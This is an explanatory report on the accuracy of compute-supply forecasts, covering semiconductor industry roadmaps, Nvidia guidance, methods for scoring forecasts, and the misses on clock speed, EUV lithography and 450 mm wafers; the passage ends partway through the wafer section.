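# How Well Semiconductor Roadmaps and Industry Analysts Have Forecast Compute Supply

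## What compute supply is and how forecasts of it are scored

Compute supply is the computing power that manufacturers deliver and data-center operators can put to use in a given period. For artificial intelligence, it comes mostly from AI accelerators, which are chips built or mainly sold for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Factory planners, electricity companies and investors need some idea of how many of these chips will exist in two or five years. So do researchers who try to estimate when AI systems will reach certain abilities, since developers have relied heavily on more computing power to improve their systems.

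No single agreed forecast of compute supply exists. Chipmakers have published joint tables of technical targets since the 1990s, companies tell investors what revenue they expect, and banks and market-research firms publish estimates. These forecasts cover different stages of making a computer and use different units, so comparing them fairly with the outcome has to start with the supply chain.

### From wafer to running data center

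An accelerator starts as a design. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and its annual report describes a strategy of using outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing (NVIDIA, 2026). Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU, while the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and develops its Trainium accelerators largely in-house.

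A factory, or fab, then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and label it in nanometres, though the label no longer measures a physical feature. The leading accelerators of 2025 used nodes labelled 3 to 5 nanometres. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes. The fab produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating.

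Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die, to supply it with data quickly. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the memory in one unit. Most AI accelerators use TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), so TSMC controls two steps of the chain.

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on production. The evidence is stronger for packaging, because the estimate compares use with capacity. For memory, Epoch AI used Micron's figure for the size of the HBM market as its measure of supply. A high share of that market shows that accelerators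 account for nearly all HBM purchases, which would also be true in a glut.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's products, and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro build machines around its chips. A server also needs networking, storage, cooling, a building, land and electricity, none of which Epoch AI counts in its estimate of what an accelerator costs to make. The main buyers are the largest cloud and internet companies, called hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Their spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and factories is called capital expenditure, or capex. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, hyperscale customers provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera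 Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Utilities, energy developers and landowners control the last step, although chip companies have begun to take part in it. The trade publication SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had secured 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI at a SoftBank Energy campus. It quoted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that land, power and buildings are "often two to three years out".

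A chip that has been sold may not yet be running. You et al. found it very likely that Amazon had acquired a million Trainium2 chips for one campus in Indiana by January 2026, but could not confirm that all of them were in operation. Their dataset counts chips when they are sold. A forecast of "compute in 2026" could count chips packaged, sold or in operation, and these totals differ considerably in a fast-growing market.

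### What a forecast counts

Forecasts of compute supply predict one of four quantities. The first is transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of silicon. It describes what a factory can make but not how many chips customers will order. The second is units shipped, which depends on what is counted as a unit. In late 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced sales of six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so the usual count would be three million.

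Companies have to report revenue, the third quantity, and analysts derive most of the others from it. You et al. divide a company's accelerator revenue by an estimated price per chip to get units. For Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper (the H100 and H200), Huang gave both revenue and units, $100 billion and four million chips, or $25,000 per chip. The fourth quantity is total computing power, usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which lets analysts add up different accelerators. You et al. base it on peak 8-bit operations per second. Peak speed leaves out memory and networking, so two stocks of chips with the same total may do different amounts of useful work.

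These quantities can move apart, as a made-up company with one product shows:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Price per chip | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Computing power sold (H100-equivalents) | 1.0 million | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |

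In year 2 a shortage lets the company double its price. Revenue doubles, but computing power rises by only a tenth. In year 3 a new design arrives at the old price, and computing power more than doubles while revenue stays flat. An analyst who forecast year 2 revenue correctly and used it as a forecast of compute would have been wrong by almost a factor of two.

A forecast of accelerator revenue will understate growth in compute if hyperscalers move toward their own chips. According to an estimate cited by You and colleagues, a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and has about two thirds the computing power of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000. By those figures, Amazon gets roughly three times as much computing power per dollar from its own chip. Much of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which is included in the H100's price.

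The outcomes that forecasts are scored against are often estimates too. In January 2026 You and colleagues changed their assumptions about which TPU versions Google had been buying, and about Broadcom's margins. This raised their estimates of Google's spending by about 3%, the number of TPUs by about 5% and the computing power by 36%. Their count of Blackwell chips sold by October 2025 was about 15% below Nvidia's own. With uncertainty of that size in the outcome, a forecast of computing power that misses by 10% can't be distinguished from a correct one.

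Finally, fiscal years can be confused with calendar years. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, covers most of calendar 2025. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for that year, up 65%, which puts fiscal 2025 at about $131 billion. A forecast of $216 billion for calendar 2025 would have been nearly exact, but it would look far too high if checked against fiscal 2025.

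### Who makes the forecasts

Roadmaps extend furthest into the future. A roadmap is a table of technical targets by year that an industry or a single company publishes. The joint industry roadmaps of the 1990s and 2000s reached about fifteen years ahead. Engineers from competing chipmakers wrote them with their suppliers so that makers of production equipment would know what their customers wanted and when. Company roadmaps are shorter and list products. Nvidia's current one runs from Blackwell through Vera Rubin to a generation called Feynman.

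Guidance is a company's public forecast, for investors, of its own revenue or spending, usually for the next quarter or year. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, assuming no data-center compute revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Anyone scoring a forecast with an exclusion like this has to apply the same exclusion to the outcome. Nvidia warns in its annual report that its forward-looking statements hold only as of the filing date and that it has no duty to update them.

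Guidance covers what a company expects to sell. Its purchase commitments are contracts to buy components or manufacturing capacity in later periods, and they indicate how much it is willing to risk on that expectation. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments were $390 billion in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Financial analysts at banks and brokerages forecast a company's results for clients who trade its shares, typically from the next quarter to a few years ahead. The average of their forecasts is called the consensus, and the press judges each quarter's results against it. For example, Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* put market expectations for the October quarter at about $108.9 billion. Analysts see the company's guidance before they finish their estimates, so the two forecasts are not independent, and agreement between them adds little confidence.

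Market-research firms forecast whole markets, commonly three to five years ahead, and sell the results to suppliers and buyers for planning. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a trade body, forecasts the chip industry's total sales. It collects figures from its member companies, whose market-research experts meet every May and November to agree on a forecast three years ahead. Securities traders and market-research firms use WSTS's work, so one forecast can influence several others. The member companies' experts know their order books well, but they share any blind spots their industry has.

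A total addressable market is a company's estimate of how much buyers will spend on a type of product in a given year. Executives use it to persuade investors that the opportunity is large, so there is reason to expect these estimates to run high, though that has to be checked against the record. Epoch AI measured memory supply using Micron's estimates of the total addressable market for HBM, which were $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

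None of these sources gives total computing power directly. Researchers forecast it either with a supply-chain model, which is built up from wafers, packaging, memory, power and orders, or with trend extrapolation, which continues a fitted growth rate without modelling its causes.

### Scoring a forecast

The basic measure is the outcome ratio, which is the outcome divided by the forecast. A ratio of 2 means the outcome was twice the forecast.

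Raw ratios and percentages treat forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high. Suppose sales reach $100 billion after one analyst forecast $50 billion and another $200 billion. As a percentage of actual sales, the first missed by 50% and the second by 100%. A low forecast can never miss by more than 100% on this scale, while a high one can miss by any amount, so the method favors low forecasts. The ratios of actual to forecast sales are 2 and 0.5, and their average, 1.25, wrongly suggests that the forecasts leaned low. Taking the logarithm of each ratio fixes this, and it suits sales that grow multiplicatively. In base 2, the logarithms are +1 and −1, so each analyst was off by a factor of two and the average is zero. The average of the logarithms shows whether a set of forecasts leaned low or high, and the average of their absolute values shows how large the typical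 miss was.

A score also needs the date the forecast was made, called its vintage, and the year the forecast is about. The time between them is the horizon. Forecasters revise, so a firm that publishes every six months will nearly always have a late vintage close to the actual figure. Quoting only that vintage overstates the firm's accuracy, and quoting only the earliest understates it.

Finally, a forecast should beat a naive baseline, such as "next year grows as this year did". NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, against the $108.9 billion that the market expected, an outcome ratio of 1.06. Repeating the previous quarter's $96.2 billion would have given 1.20. The analysts were clearly closer, but a "no change" forecast is easy to beat for a company whose revenue had doubled in a year.

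In a made-up example, accelerator sales are $20 billion in year 0, up from $16 billion the year before. At the end of year 0, a research firm forecasts sales of $40 billion for year 3. Actual sales are $32 billion in year 1, $50 billion in year 2 and $80 billion in year 3. At the end of year 2, the firm raises its year 3 forecast to $70 billion. The baseline assumes that sales keep growing at the latest year's rate, which is 25% at the end of year 0 and 56% at the end of year 2.

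| Vintage | Horizon | Firm's forecast | Outcome ratio (log base 2) | Naive baseline | Baseline's ratio (log base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 0 | 3 years | $40 billion | 2.00 (1.00) | $39 billion | 2.05 (1.03) |
| End of year 2 | 1 year | $70 billion | 1.14 (0.19) | $78 billion | 1.02 (0.03) |

The first forecast was half the outcome, but the simple rule of extending the latest growth rate did no better, because the previous year's growth gave no sign of the coming acceleration. The second forecast was much closer in dollars but compared far worse with the simple rule, which by then would have come within 3% of the outcome.

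Now suppose the firm's first forecast assumed 2 million chips at $20,000 each, and buyers actually paid $32,000 each for 2.5 million chips of the expected speed. The outcome ratio for revenue is still 2, but for computing power it is only 1.25. The revenue score therefore understates how well the forecast predicted compute.

A roadmap is partly a target, whereas the scoring described above treats it as a prediction that doesn't affect the outcome. Chipmakers and their suppliers spend money to meet a roadmap's dates, so when they succeed, it is partly because of coordination and effort. A roadmap that is right for ten years is therefore weak evidence that its writers could foresee events outside their control. A miss is also ambiguous, because the writers may have set an ambitious date on purpose. The same caution applies to capex guidance, because the company that issues it also carries out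 the plan.

A forecast can also affect the outcome through supply. If memory and packaging companies had believed the made-up firm's $40 billion forecast and built capacity for no more than that, year 3 sales might have stopped near $40 billion with customers still waiting to buy. The outcome ratio would have been close to 1, even though the forecast of demand would have been just as wrong.

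## The industry roadmap's forecasts of transistor size and clock speed

Gordon Moore made the oldest of these forecasts in April 1965, when he was research director at the chipmaker Fairchild. He noted that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and forecast that it would keep doing so for ten years, from about 60 components to about 65,000. In 1975, by then at Intel, he lowered the rate to a doubling about every two years. People use "Moore's law" for both forecasts, and also for a doubling every eighteen months, the version in the industry's 2001 roadmap. The choice of version affects how accurate the forecast looks, because over ten years a doubling every year multiplies the count by about 1,000, every eighteen months by about 100, and every two years by 32.

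Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, lists a 1991 processor with 1.2 million transistors and a 2001 processor with 42 million. That is a 35-fold rise, so Moore's 1975 rate was still accurate a quarter of a century later. Young's next entry, a 2005 chip with 1.7 billion transistors, is far above the trend, but it is a server chip that consists mostly of on-chip memory.

### A shared table of targets

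No chipmaker could keep up this rate alone, because chipmakers depend on suppliers that need years to develop production machines and materials. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, coordinated a fifteen-year outlook called the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), and it issued new versions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The last ITRS edition, dated 2015, came out in 2016. The engineering society IEEE then started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which gives more attention to the systems that chips go into.

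ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) was the work of 839 volunteer experts in twelve working groups covering subjects such as lithography (printing circuit patterns with light), chip design and packaging. Just over half came from chipmakers and about a fifth from equipment and materials suppliers. A central committee set headline targets in summary tables, and each group then worked out what its field would have to deliver by each year. If the committee moved a headline target forward by a year, the rows that depended on it moved with it by default.

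The committee deliberately set the headline numbers high. According to the 2001 ITRS, they were based partly on the commercial goal of keeping up the historical pace, and they helped offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. The groups color-coded each target by difficulty. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody did. Engineers called the red cells "red bricks" and a column full of them the "red brick wall". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), written when Andrew Kahng chaired the design working group, also defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

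A red number could mean either that the group expected the industry to reach the value, perhaps late, but didn't trust any current proposal for doing so, or that it expected the industry never to reach the value. The 2001 edition warns that treating every number as sure to happen "would be a serious mistake". Both kinds of red number look the same in the tables, so a reader can't tell which of these forecasts the groups believed.

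The groups forecast the wall poorly. In 1999 they warned that it might block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2003. Chipmakers kept shrinking memory cells through both dates.

### Memory dimensions: too slow, then nearly exact

The roadmap measured progress by the half-pitch of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line of a repeating pattern to the next. Multiplying the half-pitch by 0.7 roughly halves the area of a memory cell. The roadmap's date for a given half-pitch is the year when a company first makes 10,000 parts a month with production equipment and a second company follows within three months.

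The table compares three editions' targets with what happened. The 1999 targets come from *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, part of the 2000 update, which reprints them, and the 2005 targets come from ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005). For 2001, 2005 and 2007, the outcome is the figure that year's edition of the roadmap gave for the same year. For later years, it is the label Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, gave its newest process, which is only roughly comparable.

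| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 150 nm | 130 nm | – | 130 nm |
| 2005 | 100 nm | 80 nm | 80 nm | 80 nm |
| 2007 | – | 65 nm | 65 nm | 65 nm |
| 2014 | 35 nm | – | 28 nm | 20 nm |
| 2016 | – | 22 nm | 22 nm | between 10 and 19 nm |
| 2020 | – | – | 14 nm | 14 nm, but only in October 2021 |

Forecasters in the 1990s were too cautious about transistor size. According to Kahng, the 1994 roadmap assumed that half-pitch would shrink by a factor of 0.7 every three years, but the industry did it every two. At the 1994 pace, half-pitch would have gone from 350 nm in 1995 to about 180 nm in 2001. The leading companies had reached 130 nm by then and could fit almost twice as many cells on the same area. In 1999 the roadmap groups kept the three-year cycle and scheduled 130 nm for 2002. A year later, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*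 moved it to 2001 and set out three scenarios, all of which returned to a three-year cycle after that. Kahng's slides add "but….so we have said before" to the forecast of a return to three years.

The 2001 forecast that half-pitch would reach 65 nm in 2007 was exactly right. Extrapolating the recent two-year cycle would have given 46 nm and twice the actual density, so the forecast beat the trend by a wide margin. It deserves somewhat less credit than that suggests, because the same forecast of a slowdown had already failed in 1994 and 1999, and the committees that set the targets also supplied the outcome figures.

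Over longer horizons, the industry was first ahead of the roadmap and then behind it. Samsung announced 20 nm memory in March 2014, three years earlier than the 2005 table forecast, and 14 nm memory a year later than the table forecast. Errors of one to three years are small for technology forecasts made nine to sixteen years ahead.

### Transistor gates and node names

The roadmap's forecasts were much worse for the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. The 1999 edition forecast gate lengths of 20 to 22 nm for processors in 2014. Companies then shortened gates faster than expected, and the next editions extended the faster trend, with the 2001 edition forecasting 9 nm for 2016 and the 2005 edition 10 nm for 2015. In July 2005 Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the American industry on the roadmap committee, described the coming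 edition as "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several dimensions (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005). The final ITRS edition lists 24 nm for 2015, so the 1999 forecast was the closest of the three, and the revisions based on newer data were less accurate.

As these dimensions changed at different rates, the names of process nodes stopped matching any of them. The 2001 roadmap still defined a node by DRAM half-pitch, but noted that processor gates at the 130 nm node were already only 65 nm long. By 2007 the roadmap's table listed four different sizes for the same year: 65 nm for DRAM half-pitch, 54 nm for flash memory, 68 nm for a processor's finest wires and 25 nm for its gate. Chip companies still named each process with a single number, usually the previous one times 0.7. In November 2007 Intel launched a "45 nm" process whose finest wires had a half-pitch of about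 80 nm, coarser than the roadmap's 68 nm. Intel was therefore behind the roadmap in wire spacing, although its label suggested it was years ahead.

Anyone who uses node names to forecast compute should therefore calculate density from measured dimensions. The roadmap's dates also need care, because they mark first production at the leading companies. A chart in the 2001 ITRS shows most of the world's wafer capacity on much older technology.

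### Clock speed

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. By Young's figures, the clock speed of leading processors rose from 0.1 GHz in 1991 to 2.0 GHz in 2001. The roadmap's forecasts of clock speed after 2001 were further off than any of its forecasts of dimensions.

The table gives the highest on-chip clock speed forecast in four editions of the roadmap, the last of which is ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007). The bottom row gives the peak speed of Intel's top desktop processor each year.

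| Edition | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.5 GHz | 8.4 GHz (interpolated) | 12.2 GHz (interpolated) | – |
| 2001 | 5.2 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 19.3 GHz | – |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 23.0 GHz | 73.1 GHz |
| 2007 | – | 5.9 GHz | 7.3 GHz | 12.4 GHz |
| Actual | 3.8 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 5.3 GHz |

For 2010, the outcome ratio is 0.43 for the 1999 edition, 0.31 for 2001 and 0.24 for 2005. Forecasts normally improve as the date approaches, but these got worse until 2007. The outcome depends a little on the choice of processor. IBM sold a 5.2 GHz mainframe chip in 2010, but using it raises the 2005 edition's ratio only to 0.34.

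Simple rules would have forecast clock speed in 2010 better than the roadmap did. An analyst in 2005 who assumed that speed would stay at 3.8 GHz would have been within about 5% of the 2010 figure. Continuing the 2001 to 2005 growth rate of about 17% a year gives 8.5 GHz, which is far too high but much closer than the roadmap's 15.1 GHz.

The groups had some reason for confidence early on. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that chipmakers were reaching 2.1 GHz that year, the speed the 1999 table lists for 2002. By 2005, however, chips were slower than the roadmap's figures. Intel had cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004, yet the 2005 edition lists 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself, 37% more than the fastest chip in Young's lecture that March.

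An entry for the current year could be that wrong because it came from a formula. The 2005 ITRS calculated clock speed from the switching delay of a single transistor and the number of switching steps in a clock cycle. It assumed that designers would cut the number of steps to twelve by 2007, and that transistors would become about 17% faster every year after that. At that rate, clock speed would rise from 9.3 GHz in 2007 to 73 GHz in 2020. The 17% was a goal. According to Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008), the transistor tables came from a device model that the groups ran to meet targets for speed and leakage. The clock-speed row therefore shows how fast a chip would run if transistors met their target and nothing else limited its speed.

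In the 2007 edition, the design group cut its forecast of clock speed growth from 17% to about 8% a year and its forecast for 2010 from 15.1 to 5.9 GHz. A footnote explains that clock speeds had slowed in practice and that designers would have to keep a chip below 200 watts. The group responsible for transistors kept its 17% growth rate. EE Journal's *The Road Ahead* (2009) called the 2007 revision "a weighty update" and said a newcomer might conclude that the industry could not forecast far ahead. Even after the cut, the clock speed forecast for 2020 was more than twice the actual speed.

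### Why power stopped the clock

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors could run faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained this effect, now called Dennard scaling, in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its supply voltage, by a factor of 1.4, the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt) times its frequency times the square of its voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and voltage squared by a factor of 2, while frequency rises by a factor of 1.4, so power per transistor halves. The transistor also takes up half the area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast while drawing the same power.

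Raising clock speed each generation without increasing the chip's power depends on voltage falling along with transistor size. If voltage stays constant, each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit on the chip, so the chip's power doubles every generation. Even at a fixed clock speed, it would rise by about 40%.

Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on above a certain threshold voltage, and engineers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. Some current still leaks through the transistor below the threshold, and lowering the threshold by roughly a tenth of a volt or less is enough to multiply that leakage by ten. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that this behavior does not scale with size.

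Iwai (2009) compared ideal scaling with the industry's actual scaling between 1970 and 2000. Gate length fell by a factor of 100, but supply voltage fell only by a factor of about 10. Clock frequency rose about 1,000-fold, ten times more than ideal scaling allows, because designers had also reduced the amount of work per cycle. Under ideal scaling, power per chip would have risen tenfold because chips grew larger, but it rose about 100,000-fold. The industry had relied on inexpensive cooling for decades to handle the added heat, and by the early 2000s it had nearly reached the limit of what such cooling could do.

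The roadmap's writers knew about these problems. In the device tables that Kahng reproduces, the threshold voltage of fast transistors falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2013, and their leakage rises a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016. In his slides, he describes both the "power knob" and the "speed knob" as running out, and estimates that processors would need a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. He also wrote that clock frequency could no longer double with each node, because half of that gain had come from reducing the work done per cycle, which could not go much further. He expected the other half, from faster transistors, to continue.

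The groups did not make the roadmap's tables agree with each other. The 2001 edition assumes a supply voltage of 0.6 volts for 2010. The 2005 edition corrects this to 1.0 volts, which raises switching power by a factor of 2.8, yet it forecasts a higher clock speed for that year than the 2001 edition. Its tables also have clock speed rising 4.8-fold between 2010 and 2020 while voltage falls from 1.0 to 0.7 volts, which means 2.4 times as much switching power before counting any additional transistors. Over the same period, they hold the allowable power of a chip at 198 watts. Readers in 2005 could have found this inconsistency with simple arithmetic. The 2007 edition's chapter on system drivers put the practical limit even lower, at about 120 watts.

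Outsiders had spotted part of the problem earlier. *Clock Rate versus IPC*, a 2000 University of Texas paper by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, predicted that processor performance would grow more slowly because clock rates would improve less and wires would not speed up as chips shrank. The paper was right about the slowdown but only partly right about its cause, because it stressed wire delay more than power. In April 2008, Ross's *Why CPU Frequency Stalled* reported that clock rates had peaked a few years before and that going faster was not worth the electricity and heat.

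This large miss mattered less for the supply of computing power than its size suggests. Transistors kept getting cheaper and more numerous, and designers used them to build several processor cores on one chip, each running at a moderate speed. Kahng's slides had recommended this to save power. AI accelerators take the approach much further. An H100 runs below 2 GHz, about the clock speed of a 2001 processor, and gets its computing power from thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. Projecting the performance of ordinary single-threaded software from the 2005 clock speeds would have given badly wrong results, but projecting the number of transistors on a chip from the half-pitch row would have been close.

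### Prediction or coordination

The half-pitch forecasts may have been accurate because the groups judged the technology well, or because the roadmap coordinated the suppliers. Much of the industry credited coordination. Kahng wrote that the industry cannot progress without it. A lithography company developing a machine for 65 nm, for example, needs some assurance that resist makers and chipmakers will be ready in the same year.

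If coordination alone explained the roadmap's accuracy, companies should have met its dates roughly on schedule, but in the 1990s they beat them. According to the 2001 ITRS, companies often used the roadmap's numbers as targets to reach early in order to lead the industry, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. Publishing a date in a competitive industry may thus both speed up progress and make the forecast less accurate.

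Moore's 1975 rate also held for seventeen years before the first national roadmap existed, so the trend started without one, although companies may have treated Moore's law itself as a target during those years. The new roadmap may have caused some of the shift to a two-year cycle in the mid-1990s, or the shift may have come from competition between Intel and its rivals. There is no comparable industry without a roadmap to test this against.

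The half-pitch and clock-speed forecasts came from the same organization and appeared in the same table, with the same fifteen-year horizon and an overlapping set of volunteers. Suppliers could solve the half-pitch problem by spending money on better machines, and those forecasts held. The roadmap's members could not use money and coordination to reduce leakage at room temperature or persuade customers to buy chips that needed exotic cooling, and the clock-speed forecasts were off by a factor of four. The roadmap seems to have been self-fulfilling only where its members could remove the obstacle. The same tables also gave dates for new kinds of equipment, such as 450 mm wafers by 2013.

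The groups may have foreseen the slowdown in memory after 2001, or their forecast may have contributed to it, since equipment makers who read that 65 nm memory was due in 2007 may have had no reason to deliver the machines for it in 2005.

### Moore's law as a statistical forecast

In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested how well a general form of Moore's law predicts the costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. In this form, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. For each technology, they fitted the rule to the data up to some year, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Moore's law did almost as well as the best performer, Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially too.

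In 2016, Farmer and François Lafond published a method for estimating how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so each year's change is the average change plus a random shock. The expected error grows with the forecast horizon and with how much the yearly changes have varied in the past. In tests on 53 technologies, the errors matched the method's predictions well. By this method, a ten-year forecast of transistor cost should come with a range calculated from past changes in that cost.

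This supports extrapolating trends in quantities such as transistor density and cost, but Farmer and Lafond left out technologies without a clear trend of improvement, so their results apply to trends that continue. Clock speed was one of the steadiest series in computing before 2004, and a forecast range based on its past changes would have been narrow and wrong. The physical constraints that gave warning of this appeared in the roadmap's leakage and power rows, a few pages from its clock-speed forecast.

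## Forecasts for extreme ultraviolet lithography, 450 mm wafers and Intel's 10 nm process

The roadmap's half-pitch forecasts held up partly because engineers could reach a given dimension in several ways. A forecast that a particular technology will enter volume production by a certain year has less room for error, because one difficult component can delay the whole technology. Chipmakers and their suppliers made many such forecasts between the 1990s and the 2010s. Those for extreme ultraviolet lithography, 450 mm wafers and Intel's 10 nm process all missed, while TSMC met its dates for new process nodes.

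### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. Leading machines of the 2000s used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can print patterns that take the older machines several. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. To make the light, a powerful laser vaporizes 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

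Photoresist needs a certain amount of light energy per unit of area, so a weak source means long exposures and few wafers per hour. According to IEEE Spectrum (2011), a machine needed about 100 watts of EUV light to process 60 wafers an hour and 250 watts to process 125. In July 2011 the American company Cymer, which made most of the light sources for the Dutch machine builder ASML, was still upgrading them to 11 watts. The ASML machine at Imec, a Belgian research institute, processed roughly a tenth of its target of 60 wafers an hour. Such a machine cost about $120 million, which no chipmaker could earn back at that rate.

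In the mid-1990s, the industry roadmap called for a new kind of lithography in volume manufacturing by 2005. In 1997 Intel organized EUV LLC, a group of companies that paid American national laboratories $250 million for research and wanted a machine ready for the factory floor in 2004. When that date passed, ASML and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon told customers to expect production-ready machines by 2009. ASML (2006) said publicly only that it could ship "pre-production" machines as early as 2009 if customers committed to them, and it shipped the first in 2010. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010), a March 2010 presentation of the roadmap's 2009 edition, listed EUV as an option for memory and processors in 2013, with a question mark, and again for 2016. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013. Samsung and TSMC sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019, fourteen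 years after the roadmap's original date.

The light-source suppliers missed their short-range targets too. When Cymer delivered its first EUV source to ASML, it claimed a record 75 watts and expected 100 watts within the quarter, according to Silicon Semiconductor. The record was evidently a poor guide to output in a working machine, where the figure in 2011 was 11 watts. In July 2011 both of ASML's suppliers promised about 100 watts by the end of the year. *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011) reported that by October ASML had moved its target for commercial productivity to mid-2012. In 2014 ASML was aiming for 125 wafers an hour in 2015, but it didn't reach that rate until July 2017, when it also demonstrated a 250-watt source.

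Measured source power would have been a better guide than the promised dates. In Semiconductor Digest's *EUV* (2014), Kurt Ronse of Imec said that sources in the field had reached 40 to 60 watts. Growth from 11 watts in 2011 to about 50 in 2014 is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. At that pace, power would have reached 250 watts in 2017, which is when it did. But two data points make a weak trend, and observers disagreed about the second. Nanowerk (2014) reported that most sources produced only 10 to 15 watts that April, which would have implied almost no progress in three years.

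Pessimists also got EUV wrong. VerWey quotes a keynote speaker who predicted in 2005 that nobody would ever use it to print a wafer for profit.

The EUV delay did little to reduce the supply of computing power. Engineers kept using the older lithography by splitting each fine pattern over several exposures, a method called multipatterning. It is slow and expensive. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV. But multipatterning let memory makers keep to the roadmap's half-pitch dates even though EUV, which was supposed to make those dates possible, ran a decade late. It also reduced the pressure on EUV developers, which probably lengthened the delay.

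### 450 mm wafers

Chipmakers process whole wafers at a time, so larger wafers spread the cost of many steps over more chips. The industry moved to 200 mm wafers around 1990 and to 300 mm around 2000. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, and chipmakers hoped it would cut costs by about 30%.

In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they would work with suppliers toward a 450 mm pilot line in 2012. The roadmap committee adopted that date, and Allan reported that it expected production in 2014 to 2016. Another ten-year gap between wafer sizes would have put the change at about 2010, so the committee's forecast was already more cautious than the trend. The committee also warned that the timing depended on the whole supply chain being ready, as well as on technical problems.

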